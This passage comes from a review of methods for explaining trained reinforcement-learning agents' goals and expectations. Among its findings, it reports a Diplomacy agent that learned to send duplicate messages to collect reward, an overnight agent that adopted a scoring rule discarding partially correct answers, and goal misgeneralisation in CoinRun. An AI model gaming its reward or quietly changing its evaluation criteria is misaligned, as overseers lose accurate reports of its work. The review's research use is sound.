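First, a rule-based program describes each state and action from 50 runs in words, from the agent's point of view. GPT-4 Turbo then receives the full log with instructions to look for recurring patterns, measure efficiency and work out how far the agent can see. It writes ten summaries. To choose one, the program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, and picks the summary fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues found that summaries near the average were too general, while those far from it gave too much detail about particular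 situations.

This explainer had access to the reward. Every line of the log includes the reward earned so far, and the prompt gives the goal as maximising that reward by opening the door. The agent's main goal as described in the summary, to find a key and open a door, repeats what was in the prompt. The study is good evidence about whether a language model can describe how an agent pursues a known goal, but not about whether the model can work out an unknown one.

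Six graduate students with experience of training agents watched two-minute videos and wrote their own summaries. Admoni and colleagues split these summaries into separate points and measured recall, the share of a student's points that also appeared in the language model's version, with a partial match counting as half. If a student made six points, of which four matched fully and one partly, recall would be 4.5/6 = 0.75. Average recall was 0.81. The students then judged the language model's points that they had not made themselves. Including these, average precision, the share of the language model's points that were correct, was 0.82.

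These scores are high, but agreeing with a point after reading it is easier than coming up with it. Two minutes of video is also too little to check a statement about 50 runs. The sample summary that Admoni and colleagues published, for an agent trained to open the door efficiently, contains at least one error: it refers to 70 episodes, although the log had 50. (The language model may have taken the 70 from the step limit in the prompt.) The summary also states that the agent probably has a limited range of vision and might do better with a wider one, which could lead a layperson to ask the maker for a better camera. But this agent could see every cell in front of it. The prompt had suggested that the agent might see only part of the grid, so the language model may have reported a limitation because it was told to look for one.

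In the user study, 192 people watched a longer video of an agent and then compared the written summary with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5% considered it better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants then received either a text or a set of clips and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips for any of the three agents tested, although readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the clips for an agent that could see only nearby cells. By contrast, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found in a study of 20 people that a new kind of summary for teams of agents improved people's answers to questions, but that they showed little preference for it.

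Comments in the study by Admoni and colleagues suggest that people liked the text partly because it seemed to contain inside knowledge of the agent. A participant who had noticed some odd turns wrote, "The summary explains why." Another believed that the text revealed some of the agent's code, such as a rule to turn right at every wall. GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the code. It found the pattern in the log, and a careful viewer might have found it too.

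### Training the explainer

Both of these methods use a language model without further training. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train one specifically to explain decisions, and judge each explanation by whether a reader could use it to work out what the agent did. The explainer receives the events leading up to a decision but not the decision itself, so it can't just restate it. Other language models act as the reader and estimate how likely each possible action is, given the explanation.

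Suppose the charger robot is at the fork, and a reader model gives the safe route a probability of 40% before any explanation. If the first sentence raises this to 70%, the explainer receives a reward of 0.30. If the second lowers it to 65%, the reward is −0.05. The explainer also receives a bonus at the end if the reader model's top choice is correct. Over many examples, it learns to write sentences that lead readers to the right action.

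Reader models stand in for people, and their estimates contain errors. Yang and colleagues therefore train another network on the estimates of three reader models to better match how people would judge the explanation. They prove a limit on how far the network's scores can differ from human judgements, but the main proof assumes that the reader models' errors follow a bell curve.

In StarCraft II battles, GPT-4o correctly identified the agent's action from 76% of the trained model's explanations. This fell to 64% when the explainer had trained directly on the reader models' estimates, and to 46% with explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI model not specially trained for the task. Some explanations directly revealed the action, but hiding those words lowered the score by only about two percentage points.

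The evidence from people is less relevant because it covers only maths problems. Yang and colleagues recruited 45 participants and report that people inferred the chosen answer 89% of the time, compared with 64% for the next best method. These results don't show whether people would understand a game-playing agent any better. The explainer also had access to the agent's earlier rewards, so the method has not been shown to work without them.

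A deeper problem is that the training signal rewards explanations that help readers predict what the robot will do, whether or not the reasons given are correct. An explanation that the robot takes the long route to avoid a carpet would lead a reader to the right prediction just as well as one about falls, so the explainer would receive the same reward.

### Reading the logs of language-model agents

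The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Admoni and colleagues used language models from 2024 or earlier, and neither appears to have a published replication with current models. Newer models would probably invent fewer facts and make better use of long logs. Most user studies now examine agents that are themselves language models. Their logs are already mostly text and need no captioning program, but can be far too long to read.

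The most informative of these studies is *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and studied how its behaviour changed during training. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game log, reducing it from about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 10,000, and then summarised those summaries in batches. From the batch summaries, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed 14 hypotheses, one of which was that the agent increasingly focused on opposing Germany.

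Three developers of the training environment judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring, and said yes 90% of the time. Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped language models and people tell early excerpts from late ones. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses made a significant difference for the language models. In a study of 32 people, only one of the six hypotheses tested raised accuracy above what people achieved without help.

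The test put the summaries at a disadvantage because they described trends across whole games, while the excerpts were only about 250 tokens long, and each hypothesis received only around 15 responses. But a method that looked for finer patterns, using the internal activity of a separate language model as it processed the logs, did better on the same test, with 7 of its 12 hypotheses raising accuracy. The developers' approval poorly predicted which descriptions people could use.

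Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make logs easier to explore with *Atlas*, which shows an agent's decisions as a branching diagram that includes the options it rejected. They describe a researcher who returns in the morning to find that an agent has run 46 experiments overnight, dropped four of six model families and adopted a scoring rule that threw out partially correct answers. The researcher could ask for a summary, but would first have to know that these choices were worth asking about. Fourteen researchers reported that Atlas made decisions clearer and reduced their workload, compared with a standard chat window and list of files.

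Two small studies measured how well people performed with different interfaces. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs with 93% accuracy using a new interface, compared with 80% using a standard log viewer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors faster with an interface designed for checking agents that operate a computer. Both studies tested complete interfaces, so they don't show how much a written summary would help on its own. Finding a fact in a log is also easier than understanding why the agent acted as it did.

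### Whether the reasons have to be true

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drives the agent's choices. Plain-language explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, and more data does not necessarily change that. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that "Detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence."

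A complete log can mislead, as the Diplomacy agent shows. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a rewarded habit spreading to a similar action. They could recognise the pattern because they knew the reward function. A language model given only the log might easily have written that the agent repeated its notes to remember them better.

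Explanations can be checked before people rely on them. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes a verification method and a set of test scenarios in Crafter, in which a language model answers questions about how a trained agent plays. A language model also grades the answers for faithfulness. This reduces the human work needed for testing, but the grader could share the explainer's assumptions about what a sensible player would do.

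Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not represent the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough to be useful". People can plan around others, including their pets, with only a rough idea of what those others are thinking.

This is a fair defence of the use they tested, predicting an agent's next move. It is weaker when the reader wants to change what the agent does. An owner who believes the charger robot is avoiding a carpet will predict its daily trips as well as one who knows about the falls. But if the first owner takes up the carpet and has the robot retrained, it will still go the long way round.

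## Whether the agent's expected outcomes can be recovered after training

To find out whether the charger robot takes the long route to avoid falls, an explainer could simulate the short route and count the falls. But a simulation shows what would happen now, which may not be what the robot learned to expect.

Suppose the owner repairs the floor without retraining the robot. The risk of a fall on the short route drops from 19% to about 2%, but the robot keeps going the long way because its Q-values, learned on the old floor, still reflect the 19% risk. An explainer that relies on simulation would correctly report that the short route is quick and nearly always safe, but this would make the robot's choice look like a mistake without explaining it.

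Yau and colleagues want to explain decisions by the outcomes an agent expected when it learned its values. These expectations are averages built up during training. They can differ from simulations if the environment has changed, if the learning method is biased, or if the agent learned from old stored experiences that represented the task poorly. Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can recover these expectations from a finished agent that learned in the usual way.

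### Two futures with the same value

Their proof uses a small decision tree. An agent moves up or down twice, and only the second move earns a reward:

| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

A trained agent can get a return of 2 after either first move, so both moves have a Q-value of 2. We can't tell from these values whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice. Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method can recover the expected future when there is more than one best policy, and that no such method is guaranteed to be correct in general.

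The tree supports the narrower conclusion that a single Q-value doesn't identify a future. Someone who also has the agent's other Q-values and knows where each move leads can infer more about what the agent will do. After a first move up, the values are 2 for going up again and 1 for going down, so the agent will go up. That leaves only the tie at the start, which anyone with a simulator can settle by running the agent.

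A simulator doesn't help with the repaired floor, though, because the old risk is gone from the house and only the robot's Q-values still reflect it.

### Learning forecasts for a finished agent

An explainer can learn much about a trained agent from new experience. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* trains predictors to estimate how often an event will happen within one step, within two steps and so on, then subtracts consecutive estimates to get the chance at each step. On the charger robot's short route, the chance of a fall is 10% within two steps and 19% within three, so the chance of a fall on step 3 is 9%.

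The paper's test case is a simulated taxi that burns fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up its passenger on step 4 or 5 and finish around step 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. A passenger could understand these forecasts without knowing the taxi's rewards.

The predictors' errors were tiny on average, but the worst error in a predicted probability was 0.28 for actions the taxi would choose and 0.78 for actions it would reject. The 0.78 error is a concern for "why not" questions, because their answers depend on forecasts for rejected actions.

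These forecasts describe what the taxi will do in the environment where the predictors learned. If traffic had become lighter after the taxi was trained but before the predictors were, the forecasts would reflect the lighter traffic rather than the traffic that shaped the taxi's choices.

### Keeping a tally during training

Yau and colleagues solve this by recording the agent's expectations while it learns. Beside each Q-value they keep a belief map, which is a running tally of how often the agent can expect to visit each state and take each action there:

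H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) counts one visit to the current state and action, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with 1(s, a) in place of the reward. Like the influence predictors described earlier, the map is trained alongside the agent and does not affect its choices.

A full belief map has an entry for every state and action, but three totals are enough for the charger robot: steps, falls and arrivals. In the earlier Q-learning example, a fall cut the robot's estimate for step 2 of the short route from 3.99 to −1.51. With α again at 0.1, the tally keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the new experience:

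| | Steps | Falls | Arrivals | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 2.71 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 3.99 |
| The new experience | 1 | 1 | 0 | −51 |
| After the fall | 2.539 | 0.271 | 0.729 | −1.51 |

The Q-value falls by the same amount as before, but now there is a record of why.

Multiplying a belief map by the rewards always gives back the Q-value. To see why, suppose both start at zero, so that they agree, and write R for the list of rewards. After an update, the map times the rewards is

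(1 − α) H(s, a)·R + α [ r + γ H(s′, a⁺)·R ]

If H·R and Q agreed before the update, H(s, a)·R is the old Q(s, a) and H(s′, a⁺)·R is Q(s′, a⁺). The expression then equals the new Q-value that Q-learning calculates, so the two still agree after this update and every later one.

By the end of training, the robot's tally is (3.71, 0.19, 0.81) for the short route and (8, 0, 1) for the safe route. Multiplying the short route's tally by the rewards (−1, −50, 20) and adding the results gives its Q-value, 2.99. An explainer can report both tallies without mentioning a reward: "On the short route I expect to fall about one time in five. On the safe route I expect to arrive every time, in eight steps." If the owner repairs the floor but doesn't retrain the robot, the tally will still show the old risk, which correctly explains why the robot keeps taking the safe route.

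Discounting makes the tallies harder to read. With γ at 0.9, a guaranteed arrival on step 8 counts as only 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which an owner could easily mistake for a 48% chance.

Counting future visits is an older idea. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) describes the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which also gives Q-values when multiplied by rewards. Yau and colleagues' contribution is to update the tally in step with the agent's learning, so that it reproduces the agent's errors. By contrast, a successor representation calculated for the robot's policy after the repair would include the new 2% risk.

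### A blackjack player that stops too early

Yau and colleagues use a simplified game of blackjack to show why reproducing errors is valuable. In the game, a player draws cards or stops, and loses by going over 21 ("going bust"). They assigned separate states to outcomes such as going bust and winning, so that the belief map would count each one separately.

One agent was well trained, while another learned from a small, fixed set of past experience and tended to stop drawing too early. Simulating the second agent would show this habit but not the reason for it. The agent's belief map showed that it stopped early because it had learned to overestimate its chance of going bust if it drew another card. A card player could understand this explanation, and an engineer could act on it by giving the agent more varied experience.

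In Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the belief map was much more spread out than the simulated future. Yau and colleagues think this is because the simulation always followed the same path from a given start, while the agent received only rough categories of position and speed, each covering many possible futures.

Yau and colleagues used belief maps to compare actions in a taxi game. In one position, the best action had a Q-value of −2.37 and the second best had −5.20. The maps showed that the second would leave the taxi stuck. In another position, the maps showed two different routes. Yau and colleagues describe these as equally good and as a real case of the ambiguity in their tree, but the printed Q-values are 7.71 and 7.08, so the agent's estimates were close but not equal.

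The map is guaranteed to match the Q-values only for tables that start at zero. If the map starts with random numbers, it may disagree with the Q-values at first, but it eventually reaches the right counts. Deep networks start with random weights and only approximate their targets, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Yau and colleagues still obtained usable maps from networks, but the comparisons for the taxi were less clear. They warn that a faulty map could lead someone to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and "correct" it harmfully.

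The size of the belief maps is another problem. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so a complete set of maps contains 3,000 tallies of 3,000 entries each, or nine million numbers. Yau and colleagues suggest counting concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states. They did not test the maps on users.

### Building the forecasts into the agent

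Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, go a step further and make the agent choose by its forecasts. A designer names properties of the future, such as landing safely or using the main engine. One part of the network predicts how much of each will follow an action, and another part calculates the Q-value from those predictions alone:

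Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), …)

The F terms are the predictions, and C is the rule that combines them. For the charger robot, the F terms could be the predicted numbers of steps, falls and arrivals, and C could multiply them by −1, −50 and 20 and add the results. The named properties don't have to be parts of the reward, as they do in reward decomposition, because the agent learns C from experience.

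C may be more complicated than a sum, which makes it harder to say how much each prediction contributed. Suppose a delivery robot's Q-value is the expected number of parcels times the expected tip per parcel. One route has 3 expected parcels and an expected tip of 2, so its Q-value is 6. Another has 1 expected parcel and an expected tip of 1, so its Q-value is 1. Lin and colleagues move gradually from the worse option to the better one and average the effect of each prediction along the way. The 2 extra parcels are multiplied by the average tip of 1.5, so they contribute 3. The increase of 1 in the tip is multiplied by the average of 2 parcels, so it contributes 2. These contributions add up to 5, the full difference between the two Q-values.

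Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its parts add up to the difference in Q-values between two actions. They criticise explanations based on simulation because these aren't tied to the calculation the agent used to choose its action. A sound explanation can still contain false forecasts, and some of the most useful explanations came from agents whose forecasts or priorities were wrong.

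In Cartpole, an agent near the right-hand edge of the track sensibly pushed the cart left, mainly because of the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then gave it the mirror image of the same situation. It should have pushed right, but it preferred left again, towards the nearby edge, mainly because of the pole's angle. It had not learned how dangerous the left-hand edge was, probably because it had rarely been there in training.

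Another agent played a two-lane strategy game built in StarCraft II. Facing a large attack in the bottom lane, it had enough money to defend itself but bought only one building and lost. It correctly forecast that a stronger defence would protect the bottom base, but it also forecast so much damage to the enemy in the top lane that saving money for that lane looked better. The opponent it had trained against had never beaten it with such an attack.

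The agents learned about as well as standard ones, and by the end of training their forecasts were close to the simulated outcomes. However, someone must choose the properties and build them in before training starts, and one version of the strategy agent had 131. The designers also took some properties from the variables used to calculate the reward, so the method suits cases in which only the user lacks the reward function. Lin and colleagues had not yet run a user study.

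### Reading plans from the network

A trained agent may contain more information than its Q-values do. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict the next five moves of agents playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One agent, MuZero, chooses moves by trying out futures in a learned model of the game. A predictor that received only the current state and action got all five moves right 40% of the time. A predictor that also received the future MuZero had explored most got them right 87% of the time.

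Two other agents had no explicit plans. Access to their networks' internal activity moderately improved predictions of their moves, but did not help predict whether they would step on a tile the researchers had painted blue. The tile had no effect on the reward, so the networks may have ignored it. Similarly, an owner might want to know whether the charger robot will cross the carpet, but its network might contain nothing about carpets.

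Simulating these two agents in an accurate learned model gave even better predictions than reading MuZero's plans. But when Chung and colleagues made the models less accurate, predictions of moves generally worsened more with simulation than with plans.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside a Sokoban agent that had no explicit model of the game. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activity at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board. Together, the predictions often formed a complete route from boxes to targets, which changed when the initial route wouldn't work.

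The researchers then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that the probes would read "never" along the short route. They also added a signal for the first move of the long route. The agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of cases, and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Edits of similar size based on random patterns succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%. (These figures are for the network's last layer.)

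This experiment matters because a successful probe doesn't prove that an agent plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a language model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future outputs even though producing them requires no planning. A probe may also compute part of the plan itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reduces this risk by decoding all the steps of a plan at once, so the probe can't infer later steps from the ones it has already decoded.

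The Sokoban probes show that some expectations can be recovered after training, because they use the network's activity rather than its values. But Bush and colleagues trained the probes on what the agent went on to do, so they may not reveal a mistaken expectation, such as the blackjack agent's exaggerated estimate of its risk of going bust.

### Working backwards from values and choices

Q-values can sometimes reveal a mistaken expectation on their own. On the old floor, the robot's value was 3.99 just before step 2 of the short route and 11.1 just before step 3. If the robot can only fall or carry on, and p is the chance of a fall, then

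3.99 = −1 − 50p + 11.1(1 − p)

and p is 0.1. This works even after the owner has repaired the floor, because the robot's values haven't changed.

The calculation requires the rewards and a complete list of possible outcomes. Suppose the robot might also slide back to the fork, which is worth 12. A 10% chance of falling and no chance of sliding back would fit the equation, but so would a 10.7% chance of falling and a 50% chance of sliding back. If the robot had also learned values for a second reward function, they would provide another equation, which could determine both probabilities.

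*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that agents that learn values for a rich enough set of reward functions implicitly encode a unique and accurate model of their environment. The paper's algorithm, P-learning, extracts this model from the agent's Q-values, policies and rewards. In three simulated tasks, a few reward functions were enough to recover accurate models. The proof is compatible with the tree of Yau and colleagues, in which the agent learns values for only one reward function.

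A simpler test is to change one detail of a situation and see whether the value the agent assigns to it changes, as *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does in the game Crafter. If adding a carpet doesn't change the value the charger robot assigns, the carpet probably doesn't matter to its choice. A change in value would show that the carpet matters, but not what the robot expects to happen there.

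Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, don't need values at all. Their algorithm gives an agent a series of either-or goals, and each choice reveals which alternative is more likely to succeed. From enough choices, it can estimate the probability of each result of an action. (A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses agents that can't observe everything.)

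The guarantee requires a very capable agent. Suppose an agent is at least half as likely as the best possible agent to achieve any goal. The general bound guarantees an estimate of a 10% risk to within one percentage point only if that agent can pursue goals made up of about 3,600 sub-goals. The conditions were weaker in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, where the agents failed completely at some goals, but the algorithm still recovered accurate models on average. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results give no information about these probabilities.

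The main theorem concerns how the environment really works, which is not what the owner with the repaired floor needs to know. But Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm can recover an agent's own model, including its mistakes, if the agent's choices are consistent enough with that model. This result still wouldn't apply to the charger robot, which has only one goal. A fall also ends the robot's run, whereas the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

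Neither approach suits an explainer that lacks the reward function, because P-learning uses the rewards and the algorithm of Richens and colleagues has to set the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues describe their method as the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the agent's goal from its policy and a model of the environment.

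## Whether behaviour alone reveals the agent's goal

If the charger robot's owner could work out the robot's goal by watching it, nobody would need to explain its reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to calculate the goal by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Engineers mostly use the method to teach robots from human demonstrations, but the same mathematics applies to a person watching a robot.

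Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the main obstacle, which is that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. They called this degeneracy. In the extreme case, if the reward is always zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but for the charger robot it would favour the harshest penalty for falling that the method allowed, whatever the real penalty was.

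### Every penalty above 2.6 looks the same

Suppose the owner already knows that the robot loses 1 point per step and earns 20 for arriving, and wants to infer the penalty for a fall, F. The short route offers an 81% chance of arriving, takes 3.71 steps on average and carries a 19% risk of a fall, so its value is

16.2 − 3.71 − 0.19F = 12.49 − 0.19F

The safe route is worth 12, so the robot takes it whenever 0.19F is more than 0.49, that is, when F, the points lost for a fall, is above about 2.6. A robot that loses 3 points for a fall therefore behaves exactly like one that loses 50 or 5,000. Watching for longer doesn't reveal the penalty, because all these robots produce the same traces.

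The owner can learn more by changing the floor. Suppose the owner alters the risk of a fall on each of the two dangerous steps, and retrains the robot each time:

| Risk on each dangerous step | The robot takes the safe route if a fall costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 22.5 |
| 2% | 82.5 |
| 1% | 182.5 |

A robot that loses 50 points for a fall takes the safe route on the first two floors and the short route on the others. From these choices, its owner can conclude that the penalty is between 22.5 and 82.5 points, and could narrow the range by observing the robot on more floors.

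But this works only if the owner is right that falls are what matter. A second robot might lose nothing for falling but lose 3 points for crossing a carpet at the start of the short route. It would make the same choice as the first robot on each of the four floors. To tell them apart, the owner would have to take up the carpet while the risk was still 10%. The second robot would then switch to the short route, now worth 12.49, and the first would not.

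### What even perfect data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave each kind of evidence the same, assuming unlimited data. Some are harmless, such as multiplying every reward by ten. Others add rewards that cancel out. If the robot earned 5 points for entering the hallway and lost 5 for leaving it, no total would change, and no observer could detect the added rewards from its behaviour.

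Some changes to the reward function leave the Q-values the same but affect behaviour if the environment later changes and the agent is retrained. A Q-value depends only on the average reward of each step, not on how that reward varies with what happens. On step 2 of the short route, the robot has a 10% chance of −51 and a 90% chance of −1, which averages −6. A second robot that loses 6 points on each dangerous step, whether or not it falls, also has Q-values of 2.99 and 12, so even an explainer that could read them perfectly couldn't distinguish the two robots. If the owner then cuts the risk to 1% per step and retrains both, the first robot switches to the short route, as before, but the second still goes the long way because the short route is worth only 5.68 to it.

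Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If someone infers a reward function from Q-values, or from anything calculated from them, and the environment's transition probabilities then change, the inferred function may be wrong by any amount wherever those probabilities changed. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the outcome of a step, as the penalty for falling does. The ambiguity is harmless only when every candidate reward function gives the same prediction. For example, an owner who wants to know which way the robot will go tomorrow on the same floor doesn't need to know the penalty.

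Traces of optimal behaviour are more ambiguous than almost any other source that Skalse and colleagues analysed. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more, if it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Suppose the robot chooses the short route with probability

1 / (1 + e^(0.5 × gap))

where the gap is the safe route's value minus the short route's. It would take the short route on 44% of trips if a fall cost 5 points, 16% if it cost 20, and 1% if it cost 50. An observer who knew this formula could work backwards from the frequency to the penalty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for agents with this kind of built-in randomness, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. The owner of a finished robot that always takes its best route has neither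 the mistakes nor, usually, the extra environments.

### An agent that may be mistaken

These calculations assume that the agent is good at maximising its reward, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Yau and colleagues' blackjack agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its risk of going bust. An observer who assumed that it estimated the risk correctly might conclude that its reward function penalised going bust more than other ways of losing.

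Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. If the planner is unknown, any reward function fits any behaviour. The charger robot's goal might be to fall, with a planner that always chooses the worst action for that goal. Testing it on extra floors wouldn't reveal this, because it would behave like the ordinary robot on all of them.

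Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the agent's goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward and the planner produces the same behaviour and adds very little to that length. An even simpler explanation is that the agent has no goal and follows fixed rules. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's rationality that can't come from its behaviour.

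Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns inferring human preferences. It is less of a problem for someone explaining a trained agent, who knows that training pushed the agent towards higher reward and can therefore dismiss the idea that the robot wants to fall. But that person still can't tell from this where training fell short. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a wrong model of how behaviour relates to reward as a separate problem from the ambiguity.

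### Choosing situations that give the goal away

Choosing situations that reveal an agent's priorities can work much better than waiting for informative behaviour. A self-driving car on an empty motorway keeps to its lane and the speed limit, whatever its priorities. If it has to merge close to another car, it must either speed up and cut in front or brake and slot in behind, and its choice shows how it weighs safety against speed. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, developed a program that picks situations like this merge.

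Their simulated car had a reward function with five weighted features, including its distance from the other car and from its goal. The program searched 21,216 traffic situations for up to ten examples. It chose each one to raise a simulated viewer's belief in the true weights as much as possible, following Bayes' rule:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

Here θ is a candidate set of weights, and P(example | θ) is how likely the viewer thinks that piece of driving would be if the car had those weights.

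The program's choice of examples depends on how it models the viewer. A perfect reasoner would reject any reward weights that would have led to even slightly different driving, so the program needed to show only one example. Real people can't see such small differences. The most successful of the other models assumed that viewers reject a set of weights only when it would have put the car in a visibly different place on the road.

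Huang and colleagues tested the examples on 161 people, after excluding those who failed an attention check. Participants watched the examples, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. Their scores combined accuracy with confidence. Examples chosen for the realistic viewer led to significantly better scores than the single example chosen for the perfect viewer, but not significantly better scores than eight examples from random situations, which the researchers showed to another 28 people.

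The number of examples had almost no correlation with the scores (0.03). Scores depended more on whether people had seen both sides of a trade-off. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one did worse on merging than people who had seen neither, because they tended to assume that it always merged in front. When Huang and colleagues added examples to cover every type of manoeuvre, their method did beat random examples, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.049), without any correction for the number of comparisons. For the charger robot, showing both sides of the trade-off would mean showing it taking the long route when the risk is 5% and the short one when the risk is 2%.

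Later work compares each demonstration with what the viewer probably expected. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a robot that loses 3 points for entering mud and 1 for each move. If the robot takes two extra moves to avoid mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two moves. If it then walks through mud where a detour would take four extra moves, the viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is no larger than the penalty for four moves.

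In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests between demonstrations and used people's answers to decide what to show next. This reduced the regret of those answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward a robot would lose by following the route a person predicted instead of the best one. Narayan extended this work by asking people to correct deliberately wrong demonstrations, and found that participants who reasoned from behaviour to rewards made the best predictions. Narayan also notes that in earlier studies, people's understanding of complicated policies seemed to reach a limit, even with several kinds of help.

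These methods communicate a reward function that the explainer already has, because the program uses it to choose which clips to show. Huang and colleagues also assume that viewers know which features might matter. Viewers can also misperceive what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an earlier experiment with a simulated robot hand, in which people watching a video sometimes believed that the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

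### Viewers who copy instead of inferring

Some viewers predict that an agent will do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen, without thinking about its goal. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) made one kind of summary for these viewers and another for viewers who infer rewards, then tested what happened when the summary didn't match the viewer.

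In simulations, a mismatch usually made predictions much worse. The researchers then gave 147 people a summary of one of two agents and asked them to predict nine further actions. One agent crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour gave a different reward. The other chose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements, whose names the researchers had disguised.

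| | Summary for imitators | Summary for goal-inferrers | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% correct |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% correct |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching new patients to similar ones in the summary, and only one described anything like inferring a goal. The summary designed for people who infer goals therefore suited almost no one, and participants predicted significantly less accurately with it. In the grid, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described imitating, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no difference there, but people who described inferring a goal got 66% of predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. These groups contained only 20 and 11 people, and those who happened to understand the agent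 may have been better able to describe its goal.

Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on imitation in unfamiliar settings, where they most need an explanation. Imitation works as long as the new situation resembles an old one. An imitator who has seen the charger robot take the long way a hundred times will still predict the long way after the owner repairs the floor and retrains the robot.

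### When the agent learns a different goal

An agent can earn high rewards throughout training while learning to pursue something other than the reward, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. The reward function, which this report has so far treated as the right answer for viewers to recover, may therefore differ from the agent's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles on its way to a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, nothing else earned any, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

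The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall each of the 114 times it got there. An explanation based on the critic's values would have identified the wall as the goal, although the actor kept moving right.

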